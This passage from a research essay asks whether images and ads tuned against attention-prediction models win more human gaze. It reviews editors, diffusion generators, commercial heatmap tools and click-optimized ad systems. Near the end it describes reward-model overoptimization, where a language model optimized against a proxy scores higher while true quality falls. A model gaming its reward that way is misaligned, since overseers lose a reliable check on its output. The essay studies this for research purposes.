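This advantage largely disappears when the object has to stay in the picture. Gatys and colleagues' network couldn't delete the man's face, and people looked at him more after an edit meant to make them look at him less. The photographers in Miangoleh and colleagues' study rated GazeShiftNet's effectiveness at 7.36 out of 10 for making objects stand out, but only 4.78 for making them less distracting. GazeShiftNet can dim or recolour a distractor but can't paint over it.

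Aberman and colleagues also ran a small test of increasing attention to chosen regions, using 13 pictures edited by the GAN, which could, for example, add a moustache to a face or give a church more prominent domes. Average viewing time for those regions rose from 985 to 1,548 milliseconds, a significant increase of 57%. People also seemed to look there sooner, but that difference wasn't significant.

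The test shows that a predictor can guide an editor towards things people actually look at. However, these edits add new content to the picture, and the supplement gives no predicted gains to compare with the viewing times. The kettle's maker would also have to accept whatever the generator added to the kettle.

The client wants to remove the distractor from the poster and also draw more attention to the kettle. If the headline disappears and the other scores stay the same, the kettle's predicted share must rise, but real viewers might shift all the attention they gave the headline to the woman's face. Aberman and colleagues measured gaze on the distractor, and a designer would need the same measurement for the object that was supposed to benefit.

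### Editors with a separate check on realism

Miangoleh and colleagues later tried to control realism more directly by training a network to recognise realistic edits before they trained the editor. They made the realistic examples with slight adjustments, such as exposure changes of up to 15%, and the unrealistic ones with extreme adjustments. The network learned to give scores in between, and the same change could score lower on some objects than on others.

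The editor then minimizes:

L = (1 + L_realism) × exp(wS)

L_realism is zero until the realism score falls by more than 0.1, then grows with the fall. S is the average relative drop in the region's predicted saliency, so it is negative when the saliency rises. For making objects stand out, w is 5. A 20% rise in predicted saliency reduces the exponential from 1 to 0.37, and a doubling reduces it to 0.007, so a more extreme edit would reduce it very little further.

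The formula penalizes unrealistic edits fairly weakly. If the realism score runs from 0 to 1, the largest possible fall multiplies the loss by only 1.9. On a single photograph, raising predicted saliency by a further 13% of its original level would cancel that. The exponential mainly prevents a few photographs with huge predicted gains from dominating the training. The limits on the settings therefore still matter. Miangoleh and colleagues allow exposure to change by at most a factor of two, while GazeShiftNet allows a factor of eight.

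Eight professional photographers and photo editors rated the results from 1 to 10. For making objects stand out in 77 Mechrez images, the averages were:

| Method | Effectiveness | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| MEC | 7.06 | 7.31 |
| HOR | 7.04 | 5.18 |
| Miangoleh and colleagues | 6.24 | 8.88 |

The paper's text describes HOR's effectiveness as low, although HOR's effectiveness rating is almost the highest. The new method's edits looked far more natural than HOR's, but the photographers found them somewhat less effective, which is the same trade-off as in the earlier gaze study.

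The ratings for reducing distraction depended on who had chosen the pictures. On the 30 stock photographs, the photographers rated the effectiveness of Aberman and colleagues' convolutional network at 4.04 and the newer method at 6.36. On 14 pictures from Aberman and colleagues' project page, the network scored 7.08 and the newer method 6.83. People tend to put their best examples on a project page, so 4.04 may be closer to what a new user of the network should expect.

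The photographers gave opinions about attention, but the study has no gaze data, so it can't show whether the realism check raised the realised share. The photographers also saw the original, the outline and the edited picture together, so they knew exactly which object was supposed to change. Someone walking past the kettle poster wouldn't know that.

Another approach is to train the gaze model on edited pictures. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026) describes a network that takes a picture and the location of a local AI edit, and generates a sequence of fixations. It is meant to predict whether the edit will draw attention, to help decide how to label AI-edited images. Because its training data include people's responses to edits, it may be a better check on an edited poster than a model trained only on ordinary photographs. However, the training recordings came from webcams, and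 12.4% of the gaze samples fell outside the picture. Nobody seems to have used such a model to guide an editor and then tracked viewers' eyes to test its predictions.

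## Do images generated to draw the eye succeed?

An image generator can choose an object's position, size and surroundings, which a photo editor can't. In the main eye-tracking study of such a generator, from 2024, people looked roughly where the researchers intended, and the match was almost as close as an attention predictor had forecast. But that generator learned by imitating photographs and wasn't trained to raise an attention score. A system from September 2026 has increased the predicted saliency of chosen objects, but its developers report no gaze recordings.

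### From a saliency map to a picture

*GazeFusion* describes a diffusion model, the kind of generator many current image tools use. Engineers train these models by adding random noise to photographs and having a network estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the network starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a text prompt.

The researchers began with Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public text-to-image model, and attached an extra network that feeds in a second instruction, the saliency map they want. Training this network takes many pictures paired with maps, and datasets with real gaze recordings usually have fewer than 10,000 images. So the researchers took 282,000 everyday photographs from a public collection called COCO and used the attention predictor EML-Net to make a map for each. They then minimized:

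L = E ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c_t, c_s) − ε‖²

Here z_t is the photograph after t steps of added noise, c_t is its caption, c_s is its saliency map, ε is the noise, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise. The saliency map is used only as an input. The formula has no term that runs EML-Net on the generator's own pictures or rewards a high score, and the training target is always the noise added to a real photograph.

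The generator learned some of the ways photographers direct attention. Given a prompt about two people chatting and a map with two equally bright spots, it put a person at each spot. When the researchers made one spot much brighter than the other, the person there faced the camera, while the other turned away and was out of focus. For the kettle poster, a designer could paint a bright spot for the kettle and a dim one for the woman, and the generator might show her looking away.

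### Where twenty people looked

For the eye-tracking study, the researchers took 50 COCO photographs held out of training. A program wrote a caption for each photograph, and EML-Net predicted its saliency map. The generator made a new picture from each caption and map. For comparison, the researchers made 50 pictures from the captions alone and 50 from the captions plus bounding boxes, rectangles marking where each object should go. Twenty adults looked freely at each of the 150 pictures for five seconds.

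The researchers built a gaze map for each picture and correlated it with the requested map. Separately, they generated pictures from 5,000 held-out photographs in the same three ways and used EML-Net's predictions in place of human gaze:

| Instructions to the generator | Correlation, human gaze | Correlation, EML-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Caption and boxes | 0.47 | 0.54 |
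| Caption and saliency map | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Adding the saliency map raised the correlation by 0.62 when measured with EML-Net and by 0.57 when measured with human gaze, or 92% as much. The 92% isn't a realised share, because it concerns whole maps instead of one region's gain, and the two sets of pictures differ greatly in size. But it is far above the fifth to a third that Gatys and colleagues found with their editing network.

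The pictures made with boxes serve as a control because their generator did not use EML-Net. If training on EML-Net's maps had taught the new generator to exploit the predictor, EML-Net should overrate the new generator's pictures more than the box pictures. The gap between the two columns is 0.06 for the new generator and 0.07 for the boxes, so there is no sign of this.

EML-Net's ordinary errors could also explain much of the gap between 0.78 and a perfect 1. *EML-NET* (Jia and Bruce, 2018) reports a correlation of 0.89 between the model's maps and maps of people's mouse movements on real photographs from the SALICON dataset, which are also COCO images. So even a generator that reproduced the original photographs exactly might not have done much better than 0.89. The comparison is rough, since mouse movements aren't gaze and the two studies built their maps differently.

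### Why so little was lost

A generator that imitated its training data perfectly would pick at random among photographs that fit the caption and roughly match the requested map, whereas an optimizer would pick the one with the best score. EML-Net surely mislabelled some of the 282,000 photographs, and the generator will have learned those mistakes, but only as often as they occur in ordinary pictures. Training did not reward it for finding rare pictures on which EML-Net is badly wrong.

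The formula for choosing among posters, σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²), gives a second reason, since it also applies to pictures picked at random from those with a given prediction. Whole compositions differ much more than retouched versions of one photograph. If the kettle's true share of gaze varies by 15 percentage points between compositions and the predictor's error varies by 5, the realised share is 225/250, or 0.9, compared with 0.2 for the retouched posters in the earlier example.

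The requests were also easy to meet. Every requested map came from a real photograph with a matching caption, so at least one picture was known to fit both the map and the caption. All the photographs came from COCO, the collection on which EML-Net works best. On e-commerce images, Zhao and colleagues list EML-Net's correlation with human gaze maps as 0.51, compared with 0.80 for their own model. A generator trained on EML-Net's maps of product pictures would learn from much less accurate labels, so the result of 0.78 may not carry over to product advertisements.

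### Requests that don't fit the prompt

Designers will often want something that no photograph in the collection shows. When a hand-drawn map conflicted with the prompt, the generator repeatedly produced distorted objects and bodies. In one example, a baby bear had a disfigured face and the wrong anatomy.

The researchers fix this by changing the request. Their design tool finds the training caption most similar to the designer's prompt and takes that caption's saliency map. It shifts, rotates and stretches this map to match the one the designer drew as closely as possible, then gives the result to the generator. The corrected request produced a normal-looking bear, but the designer gave up some control because it also moved the generator back towards the kind of picture it was trained on.

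None of the pictures in the eye-tracking study were generated from hand-drawn maps, so it's unclear how closely people's gaze would match such a map. A distorted face might even attract more gaze than a normal one, so gaze could correlate strongly with the requested map when the picture is too distorted for any client to accept.

The researchers also extended the generator to four-second clips, but they didn't test these on people either, because reliable gaze maps for video would need far more data. They took the requested maps from 1,000 real videos and used TASED-Net, a model for video, to predict where viewers would look in the generated clips. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the requested maps, against 0.21 for clips made from text alone. The result for still images is weak evidence about video, because movement also draws attention in ways that a sequence of still frames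 doesn't capture.

### Steering towards a score

A generator can also use a saliency model more aggressively, by following its gradients while a picture is being made. Voynov, Aberman and Cohen-Or (2022), in *Sketch-Guided Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, did this with Stable Diffusion. They trained a small network to estimate the saliency map from the generator's internal features, one location at a time. At each step, they measured the difference L between this estimate and the target map, and nudged the unfinished picture to reduce it:

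z̃ = z_{t−1} − α ∇L, where α = β ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖ / ‖∇L‖

The formula makes the nudge β times as long as the generator's normal step from z_t to z_{t−1}, so β directly controls optimization pressure. In the same paper's main application, making pictures follow a sketch, Voynov and colleagues usually set β to 1.6. Higher values made the pictures match the sketch better but look less realistic.

When set to produce high saliency in part of a landscape, the generator lit that part with bright sunshine. People might well look there, but nobody tracked their eyes to check. Unlike the models discussed so far, this saliency model was built to outline the main object in a picture, not to predict fixations.

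In one variant of the sketch experiments, the researchers ran an ordinary edge detector on the generator's rough guess at the finished picture and used the detector's gradients to guide generation. With weak guidance the picture didn't match the sketch, and with strong guidance the results were "nearly adversarial images". The same thing could happen with an attention predictor, because early guesses at a picture look nothing like the photographs on which either model was trained.

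Reinforcement learning would optimize even more strongly against an attention predictor. The generator would make many pictures, the predictor would score them, and training would make high-scoring pictures more likely. Image generators trained on other learned scores have exploited flaws in those scores, so this would be the most direct test of whether a generator learns to exploit an attention predictor. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The most similar work is on the advertising generators that *AutoPP* (2025) reviews and extends, which are optimized for clicks instead of predicted gaze.

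### Marking an object in the prompt

Most people who use image generators write prompts rather than draw saliency maps. GazeME, by Dang and colleagues, lets them choose an object by name. It adds one pair of markers around the object that should stand out and another pair around each object that should recede. To make the kettle stand out in a prompt for "a kettle and a woman", it would put the first pair around the kettle and the second around the woman.

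The markers mean nothing to the generator until it has seen examples. To make these, a language model wrote prompts, the generator FLUX.1-dev turned them into pictures, and a segmentation model outlined each object. The researchers then ran Zhao and colleagues' attention predictor on every picture and gave each object a score:

s = (mean saliency inside the object − μ) / σ

As in NSS, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the whole map, but the score averages over the object's area instead of over fixations. This produced 1,637 labelled pictures. Objects that scored above their picture's average got the first kind of marker, and the rest got the second. During training, the researchers randomly left out some markers, mostly those of objects with middling scores, so that the markers would work in different combinations.

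Training changed only the numbers that represent the four markers and took about two hours on one processor. As with the 2024 generator, the goal was to reproduce the example pictures, and no step rewarded a higher saliency score. An elaborate exploit is also less likely here than in a fully retrained generator, because four markers leave little room to store one.

The test used 432 prompts, each with a target object that the unmodified generator tended to make inconspicuous. The average scores were:

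| Method | Target's score |
|---|---|
| Unmodified generator | 0.179 |
| GazeME with untrained markers | 0.219 |
| Asking for emphasis in the prompt | 0.234 |
| Rewriting the prompt with a language model | 0.238 |
| Generating a picture, then editing it | 0.255 |
| GazeME | 0.276 |

Untrained markers account for 0.040 of GazeME's 0.097 rise, or about 40%. The remaining 0.057 clearly comes from training. The untrained markers may already have carried some meaning. The choice of targets probably also contributed. The targets were objects that had scored low in the unmodified generator's pictures, and some of them had probably scored low by chance. Almost any change to the prompt produces a different picture, in which such an object will tend to score higher.

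In terms of gaze, the whole rise is modest. If an object covers a fraction a of the picture, its predicted share is:

share = a (1 + s σ/μ)

Suppose the kettle covers 10% of the picture and the map's standard deviation is twice its mean. Raising s from 0.179 to 0.276 then increases the kettle's predicted share from 13.6% to 15.5%. If s stayed at 0.179 and the kettle grew to cover 15% of the picture, its share would rise to 20.4%. The score doesn't directly reward size, although size strongly affects how much gaze an object gets.

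### The same predictor as teacher and examiner

Dang and colleagues compute both the training labels and the test score with the same equation, using maps from Zhao and colleagues' predictor. If that predictor overrates shiny objects, for example, the markers will have learned to add shine, and the test will count the shine as a success. Methods that only reword a prompt were not trained on these labels, so they could not learn the predictor's biases in this way.

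The gain may still be real. EML-Net also supplied both the training maps and the predicted scores for the 2024 generator, and human gaze largely agreed with its predictions. But the differences between methods in that study were huge, while GazeME's lead over the editing method is only 0.021, which a small bias in the predictor could produce. Scoring the same pictures with an unrelated predictor would be an easy check, but the paper doesn't report one.

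The user study described earlier provides some independent evidence. Each of the 26 people compared 17 pairs of pictures, with one picture in each pair from GazeME and one from the editing method. GazeME won 68.8% of the votes for making the target stand out, 64.7% for matching the prompt and 65.6% for visual quality. Because the results are so similar, some people may simply have preferred GazeME's pictures and favoured them on every question. The votes also don't measure where people looked. The study didn't include the unmodified generator's pictures, so it doesn't show how much GazeME improved on them.

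### Which shortcuts work on people?

The rival methods that Dang and colleagues tested relied on shortcuts such as blurring the background or enlarging and centring the target. Experiments on human vision suggest that most of these shortcuts would also draw people's gaze.

Smith and Tadmor (2013) tested the effect of blur in *Nonblurred regions show priority for gaze direction over spatial blur*. They showed people three-by-three grids containing a photograph and several increasingly blurred copies of it. People looked at the sharp versions first and most often, even when the researchers equalized the contrast. However, all nine pictures had the same content, so viewers missed nothing by ignoring the blurred ones. A blurred face might still attract plenty of attention next to a sharp kettle.

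A little blur may also have no effect on where people look. According to the K-State Visual Cognition Laboratory's *Visual Resolution and Eye Movements*, blur has to pass a threshold before people become less likely to look at a region, and that threshold rises with distance from where they are looking. People notice blur before it is strong enough to affect where they look. A designer could therefore blur the background enough to annoy viewers without getting more of them to look at the kettle.

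Evidence on size and position comes from a study in which 76 people looked at 150 photographs containing 1,032 labelled objects. In *Salience-based object prioritization during active viewing of naturalistic scenes*, Nuthmann, Schütz and Einhäuser (2020) estimated how each property of an object affects the chance that someone looks at it, with the others held constant. Young adults had about a 44% chance of looking at a typical object. Their model implies that a change of one standard deviation in a single property raises this to about 69% for a larger object, 54% for a more salient one, and 49% for one closer to the centre.

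Enlarging the kettle should therefore work, partly because large objects would get more fixations even if people moved their eyes at random, as Nuthmann and colleagues point out. Their estimates come from comparing different objects, though, not from enlarging or moving the same one. Salience still had an effect after they accounted for size and position, so an object can gain attention without growing or moving.

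Aydemir and colleagues provide some evidence that editing brightness, contrast and colour can draw the eye, since their eight viewers looked more at regions edited in these ways. But those regions were already the most salient, whereas GazeME's targets start out inconspicuous. The paper's illustrations also compare eye-tracking maps of the edited pictures with SALICON's mouse-based maps of the originals. If the statistical test made the same comparison, part of the increase could come from the change in recording method.

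Of all the methods compared, GazeME changed the eight measured properties least. Dang and colleagues take this as confirmation that it redistributes saliency instead of relying on shortcuts. They may be right, since the markers may have changed things the eight measurements miss, such as which way a person faces or whether one object partly hides another, and people would probably respond to those changes. But the predictor could also be responding to something that viewers ignore. There is some evidence from human viewers that blurring, enlarging and centring work, but none yet for whatever raised GazeME's score.

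## Do advertisements tuned with attention predictors win more attention?

Nobody has convincingly shown that advertisements tuned with attention predictors win more attention. Vendors publish figures on how well their tools predict gaze on existing designs, but not on designs revised to score higher. The only direct comparison of advertisements before and after such revision seems to be a master's thesis, *The Comparative Study of Traditional and AI Eye-Tracking* (Zaviyalova and Kalinina, 2025). People looked slightly longer at the main parts of the revised advertisements, but the difference could be due to chance, and the effect on clicks varied between countries.

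### How designers use the tools

Companies have sold attention predictors for well over a decade. *Analyzing the “Opposite” Approach in Additions to Historic Buildings* lists 3M's tool, 3M-VAS, as dating from 2010, EyeQuant from 2013 and Attention Insight from 2019. They all work in much the same way. The designer uploads a draft and gets a heatmap and some scores. The designer then adjusts the layout, moves the branding and compares versions, as Dragonfly AI's *What is attention prediction in advertising?* describes.

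In Attention Insight, the designer draws a rectangle around the logo or product and sees its predicted share of attention. The tool also gives a Focus score from 1 to 100 for how concentrated the predicted attention is and a Clarity score for how clean the design is. A language model suggests improvements. For the kettle poster, the designer might see 10% for the kettle, shrink the headline, upload the poster again, see 14%, and continue until the number looks good enough.

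A person therefore decides on every change and can reject bad ones. In *The Algorithmic Gaze*, Olsen (2026) analysed interviews in which 40 advertising professionals in Germany worked with the output of two such tools. The professionals found the heatmaps plausible at first but often lost confidence when they looked more closely. For example, the tools frequently predicted high attention for disclaimer text, which people usually ignore. A designer who trusted such a heatmap might shrink the disclaimer to draw attention elsewhere, even though few viewers were looking at it.

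### What the accuracy figures mean

Loceye, the company behind VisualEyes, says the tool is 84% accurate. That figure is a correlation of 0.84 between predicted maps and maps of where people looked during their first seconds on a website, not the share of predictions that were right. The predictions therefore account for about 71% (0.84 squared) of the variation in the human maps. Some of that could come from habits that have little to do with a particular design, such as looking near the middle.

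Other vendors' percentages measure different things:

- Neurons advertises "over 95% accuracy" and results almost identical to an eye-tracking study with 100 to 150 people. In a separate validation, Neurons used a fitted curve to convert predicted attention into the percentage of people who see an element, and the curve explained 74% of the variation. If the company calculated this from the same data it used to fit the curve, the figure is somewhat flattering.
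- RealEye's *The Science Behind Our Predictions* gives an average error of 4.52% against webcam recordings. If that means percentage points of attention, it would be a small error for an element with half of the gaze but a large one for a kettle with 10%.
- 3M claims about 92% for 3M-VAS, according to *Assessing landscape aesthetic values*, for the first three to five seconds of viewing.
- Zaviyalova and Kalinina give 92.5% for Attention Insight on general images and attribute the figure to the MIT/Tübingen benchmark. It can hardly be a plain AUC on MIT300, where the leading model scores 0.894 and even the new human ceiling is 0.905. It may be a percentage of some human score.

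Customers can't use these numbers to rank the tools or to learn whether a tool can tell two versions of the same advertisement apart, which is what a designer needs. Ramsøy, who works for Neurons, makes this second point about the whole industry in *From metric to model* (2026). A measure that distinguishes a funeral from a wedding may fail on two well-made commercials for the same product. Ramsøy proposes testing each measure on a large set of real advertisements, and suggests distrusting it if their scores span less than about 20% of its scale or if more than half of the spread in scores is noise. These limits are provisional, but vendors could easily publish both figures.

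### Four steps from a heatmap to a sale

A designer who tunes the kettle poster to a predictor relies on four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. The predictions match people's gaze on existing advertisements.
2. Advertisements revised to score higher draw more gaze to the chosen element.
3. People notice the revised advertisement more when other things compete with it.
4. People remember it better, click on it more or buy more.

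There is a fair amount of evidence for the first claim, but it is mixed. Zaviyalova and Kalinina describe a test of another tool on an Instagram banner with 28 viewers. The tool's prediction for the logo was within 0.3 percentage points of the measured share, but its prediction for a face was off by 25 points. *AI meets advertising* (Olsen, 2025) compared AI tools with human eye tracking on eight static advertisements. Olsen later wrote that vendors' claims often hide significant discrepancies.

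Zaviyalova and Kalinina also tested Attention Insight's predictions for 30 elements of sealant advertisements. The predicted shares had a correlation of 0.54 with the shares of viewing time, so they accounted for about 29% of the variance in viewing time share. They did not predict how many people looked at each element (the correlation was −0.33, which was not statistically significant). One likely reason is that nearly everyone looked at most of the elements, so there was little variation to predict.

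Researchers now have better gaze data for testing attention predictors, including datasets of e-commerce images, such as SalECI, and interfaces, such as *UEyes* (2024). *ViASNet* (2026), a predictor for video, uses gaze data from 151 Dutch television advertisements, each watched by 20 people. Good predictions on such datasets support the claim that a model can predict where people look, but not that advertisements tuned with it win more attention.

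### The one direct test

Zaviyalova and Kalinina started with four banners for Penosil, a brand of construction sealants. They ran each one through Attention Insight, collected its suggestions for the brand name, product name and product image, and discarded those that conflicted with published principles about cluttered advertisements. A designer then revised each banner, and they ran it through the tool again to see whether it needed more work. The revisions didn't always improve the predicted scores.

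Sixty-six people in Estonia took part in the eye-tracking test, all of them men because most buyers of these products are men. Half saw the original banners and half saw the revised ones. Each banner appeared alone on a grey screen for five seconds. Average viewing time was longer with the revised banners for 13 of the 15 elements. Based on totals calculated from the counts in the thesis, viewers looked at an element at least once in 82% of cases with the original banners and 87% with the revised ones.

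A regression that adjusted for the viewers' age, language and familiarity with the subject estimated a gain of 0.083 seconds per element, compared with a typical viewing time of about 0.75 seconds. The results section gives a p-value of 0.080, which means that a difference at least this large would appear about 8% of the time if the revision had no effect. The discussion section gives the p-value as 0.048 and concludes that the tool can increase engagement. Even 0.080 is probably too low, because the regression treated 845 viewing records as independent although they came from only 66 people.

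The 13 elements aren't 13 separate successes, because if the men who saw the revised banners happened to be more attentive, viewing time would rise for almost every element.

Viewers took longer to find the logo on three of the four revised banners, which is a more worrying result for a client who wants the kettle noticed *first*. On one of those banners, the average time rose from 2.18 to 2.82 seconds, even though more people eventually looked at the logo, and for slightly longer.

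The study also can't separate the predictor's contribution from the designer's. The revised banners benefited from an extra round of professional work, some general principles and a language model's advice. A fairer comparison would have a designer spend the same time revising the banners without the tool.

For the third claim, the researchers showed the banners in a grid of 15 advertisements. Viewers looked at the revised Penosil banners for 0.33 to 0.61 seconds on average, which was about as long as they looked at competing brands, or longer. This doesn't show that the revision helped, because the originals may have held attention just as long. The researchers could have compared the two, since the other half of the participants saw the originals in the same kind of grid, but they analysed only the revised banners.

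Other work on whether people notice an advertisement mostly changes where it appears, not how it looks. In an industry trial, Adlook and Magna's *The Attention Advantages*, buying display space according to attention scores raised the click rate by 11%. Maryland Smith (2026) describes AdGazer, a model that uses an advertisement's design and the content around it to predict how long people will look at it, and places it accordingly. Such a model could help test a revised poster in its surroundings, but nobody seems to have used one for that.

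Zaviyalova and Kalinina tested the fourth claim with a Google advertising campaign in five countries in February 2025. The Penosil brand paid for the tool and the designs, and its national companies paid for the campaigns. The percentages of viewers who clicked were:

| Country | Original banners | Revised banners | Relative change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 0.60% | 0.71% | +19% | 0.04 |
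| Latvia | 0.83% | 0.96% | +15% | below 0.01 |
| Lithuania | 2.08% | 2.75% | +32% | below 0.01 |
| France | 1.58% | 1.45% | −8% | 0.06 |
| Spain | 1.93% | 1.77% | −9% | 0.09 |

The thesis concludes that the revision made no significant difference, because the average click rate over 20 pairs of banners was 1.59% for the originals and 1.62% for the revised versions. That test is weak because click rates varied so much between countries and banners. The results by country are more favourable, with clear gains in three countries and smaller, uncertain losses in two, but they all come from the same four designs. Millions more impressions would give a more precise estimate of how well those four revisions worked, but would not show whether revising other designs would work.

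The tool's Clarity and Focus scores together explained only about 2% of the variation in click rates. Higher Focus scores correlated with fewer clicks in Estonia (−0.71) and more clicks in Lithuania (0.68), although each country had only eight banners. No study seems to have measured whether people remember predictor-tuned advertisements better or buy more because of them.

### Advertisements tuned to clicks

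Companies have run much larger tests of advertisements optimized against models that learn from clicks. These tests provide no direct evidence about attention predictors, but they show that the missing experiment is feasible and that optimizing against a learned score can lead to real gains.

In *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a model at the Chinese retailer JD.com to predict which of two images for the same product would get more clicks. It was right 58.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They then used its predictions to train a system that designs backgrounds for product photographs. In a week-long test with more than 10 million impressions, the system's images got 7.4% more clicks than the images it made before this training. A predictor only slightly better than chance can therefore be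 useful when it makes very many choices.

Standard training on the click score alone also led the system to put popular backgrounds behind products they didn't suit, a problem the score didn't measure. Advertising professionals judged that the share of images with suitable backgrounds fell from 84% to 60%. An extra training term that rewarded suitable backgrounds kept the share at 80%. Professionals removed mismatched images before the online test, so its results don't show how customers would have reacted to them.

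What an AI system is optimized for can affect how often people click on its ads. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes a live Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company. Images from an AI system that learned from clicks had an average click rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.78% for images from an AI system optimized for beauty and 0.65% for a professional designer's images. Beauty was a reasonable stand-in for clicks, but optimizing for clicks worked better. Predicted gaze is also a stand-in, and nobody has included it in such a comparison.

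The advantage may also vary from test to test. In a second test 18 months later, the system's images led the company's own new campaign by only 3.38% to 3.24%. BestMediaInfo's *AI-generated ads deliver human-level CTR in live campaigns* reports on a study of more than 300,000 display advertisements, which matched AI-made and human-made versions from the same campaigns and found similar click rates.

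Improving an existing design may be especially hard. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes experiments in which advertisements made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than those made by human experts, while AI modifications of the experts' advertisements brought no significant gain. Designers mostly use attention predictors to modify existing drafts, although they make the changes themselves.

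### Why more gaze may not mean more sales

Suppose the designer doubles the size of the logo on the kettle poster, and its actual share of gaze rises from 10% to 20%. Shares add up to 100%, so the other elements must lose ten points between them. If most of that comes from the words "half price", fewer people will learn about the offer, and the client may sell fewer kettles. Something similar happened on the fourth Penosil banner, where average viewing time rose from 0.73 to 0.91 seconds for the logo but fell from 0.57 to 0.46 seconds for the text. A designer who checks only the logo's score won't notice such a loss.

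The heatmap also leaves out everyone who never looks. The number of fixations the kettle gets from each passer-by is, on average:

chance of looking at the poster × fixations per viewer × kettle's share

Suppose 5% of passers-by look at a poster showing a kettle, each viewer makes six fixations, and 10% of those land on the kettle. The kettle then gets 0.03 fixations per passer-by. If a revision raises the kettle's share to 15% but makes the poster duller, so that only 3% of passers-by look, and viewers still make six fixations each, the figure falls to 0.027, even though the heatmap accurately predicted the larger share. The same applies online, where a reader can scroll past an advertisement without looking at it.

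An advertisement may draw the attention of people other than those the advertiser wants to reach. A study by He and Kohlhoff shows that one group of viewers may look less at a face and more at the food in a picture than another group does, while an ordinary predictor gives the same attention map for both groups.

People can also look at an advertisement more without liking it any better. In *Eye-Tracking Analysis of Visual Attention and Preference*, Gonçalves, Afonso and colleagues (2026) showed 39 young adults pairs of advertisements for the same brand and asked them to choose one. In half of the pairs, one version was a human design that an image generator had modified to make it "more appealing". These modified versions got more fixations than the originals, but people chose them only 49.9% of the time. Advertisements that the generator made from scratch also got more fixations, and people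 chose those 59% of the time.

The difference between these two preference results was not statistically reliable, so the study doesn't prove that gaze and preference diverge. The AI versions also contained more edges, which could have drawn the extra fixations by themselves. An attention predictor might well give high scores to this kind of visual detail whether or not it makes anyone want the product.

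Studies often find that people look more at what they go on to choose, but Gonçalves and colleagues caution that in the seconds before a decision, gaze drifts towards the option a person is about to pick. Part of the link therefore comes from preference directing gaze, so a designer who attracts gaze with a bright colour can't count on winning preference too.

The link with memory is more encouraging. Zaviyalova and Kalinina cite research in which more attention to the parts of an advertisement, especially those that show the brand, went with better memory for the brand. Extra gaze on the logo may be more useful to a client who mainly wants people to remember a name than to one who wants them to take up an offer.

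### Choosing a draft and revising it again

Choosing among finished drafts is only weak optimization, but it can still increase clicks. The system in *Creative4U* (2025) selected among existing product images on the shopping site Taobao, judging them by their likely appeal to shoppers rather than by predicted gaze. In a month-long test, its choices got 2.4% more clicks than those of a standard method that learns from clicks as they come in.

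Repeated revision increases the optimization pressure because each draft starts from the last winner and moves further towards whatever the predictor scores highly. Suppose the predictor overrates large type, as the leading benchmark model sometimes does. The designer enlarges the kettle's name, sees its score rise, and enlarges it again. Each step looks reasonable, but after five rounds the type may be far larger than anyone would have chosen at the start, and much of the predicted gain may be prediction error.

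The best measurements of this come from text advertisements. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, describe a system at Meta in which a language model writes five versions of a text, a second model ranks them, and the language model studies the ranking and writes five more. The ranking model had learned from past experiments which texts people responded to. To check it, the researchers trained a separate ranking model on different experiments and used it only to score the results. The average gains over the first set of versions were:

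| Scored by | After one round | After two rounds | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding model | 0.317 | 0.330 | 0.277 |
| Separate model | 0.355 | 0.221 | 0.160 |

Both models' scores improved in the first round. In the second, the guiding model's score rose slightly while the separate model's fell by more than a third, and after the third the separate model showed less than half of its original gain. The separate model is not a human audience, and a designer may make more sensible changes than a language model. But Attention Insight's written suggestions work in a rather similar way, and a designer who can get a new heatmap in under a minute could easily go through three rounds.

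Lee and colleagues therefore stopped after one round and tested the results on people. In their main test, they sent 50 versions of a promotional email, 10 written by people and 40 revised by AI, to 5.1 million recipients. People opened the best AI version 45.1% more often than the best human one. Part of this lead comes from having more AI versions, since the best of 40 tends to beat the best of 10 even if the two groups are equally good on average.

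The ranking model predicted the final candidates' performance poorly. The version it ranked first finished 43rd out of 50, and the winner was 19th in its ranking. Six versions did better than the best human-made one. Five of those were in the model's top 30, but a random 30 would have included between three and four on average. Testing only the model's top ten would have missed all six.

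## How close is the parallel with reward-model overoptimization?

Attention predictors and reward models fail for similar reasons. The best-known finding about reward models is that when researchers optimize a language model harder and harder against one, its answers first get better and then get worse. Nobody has shown that human gaze on a chosen object follows the same curve as content is optimized against an attention predictor.

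### A model in place of people

Developers often train language models on human judgements. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers would need a great many human judgements at every stage to trace what happens as this optimization continues.

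Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of collecting human judgments by using a model instead. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and they treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

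They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, just as a designer might keep the highest-scoring of n kettle posters. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, in many small steps, to make high-scoring answers more likely.

With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small proxy gave its highest score among 10 answers, 0.23, to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Its highest score among 100 answers, 0.90, went to a description of a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34.

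The rise and fall is smooth only when averaged over many questions, and results for single questions are erratic. With 30,000 answers to choose from, the same proxy favoured one about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the right answer, the sponge. The gold model is therefore an imperfect stand-in for people, and the experiment shows how far a proxy departs from the gold model rather than from human judgement.

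### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured optimization pressure with the KL divergence, which also serves to compare saliency maps. Here it compares the probability of each possible answer after optimization, π, with its probability before, π₀:

KL = Σ π ln(π / π₀)

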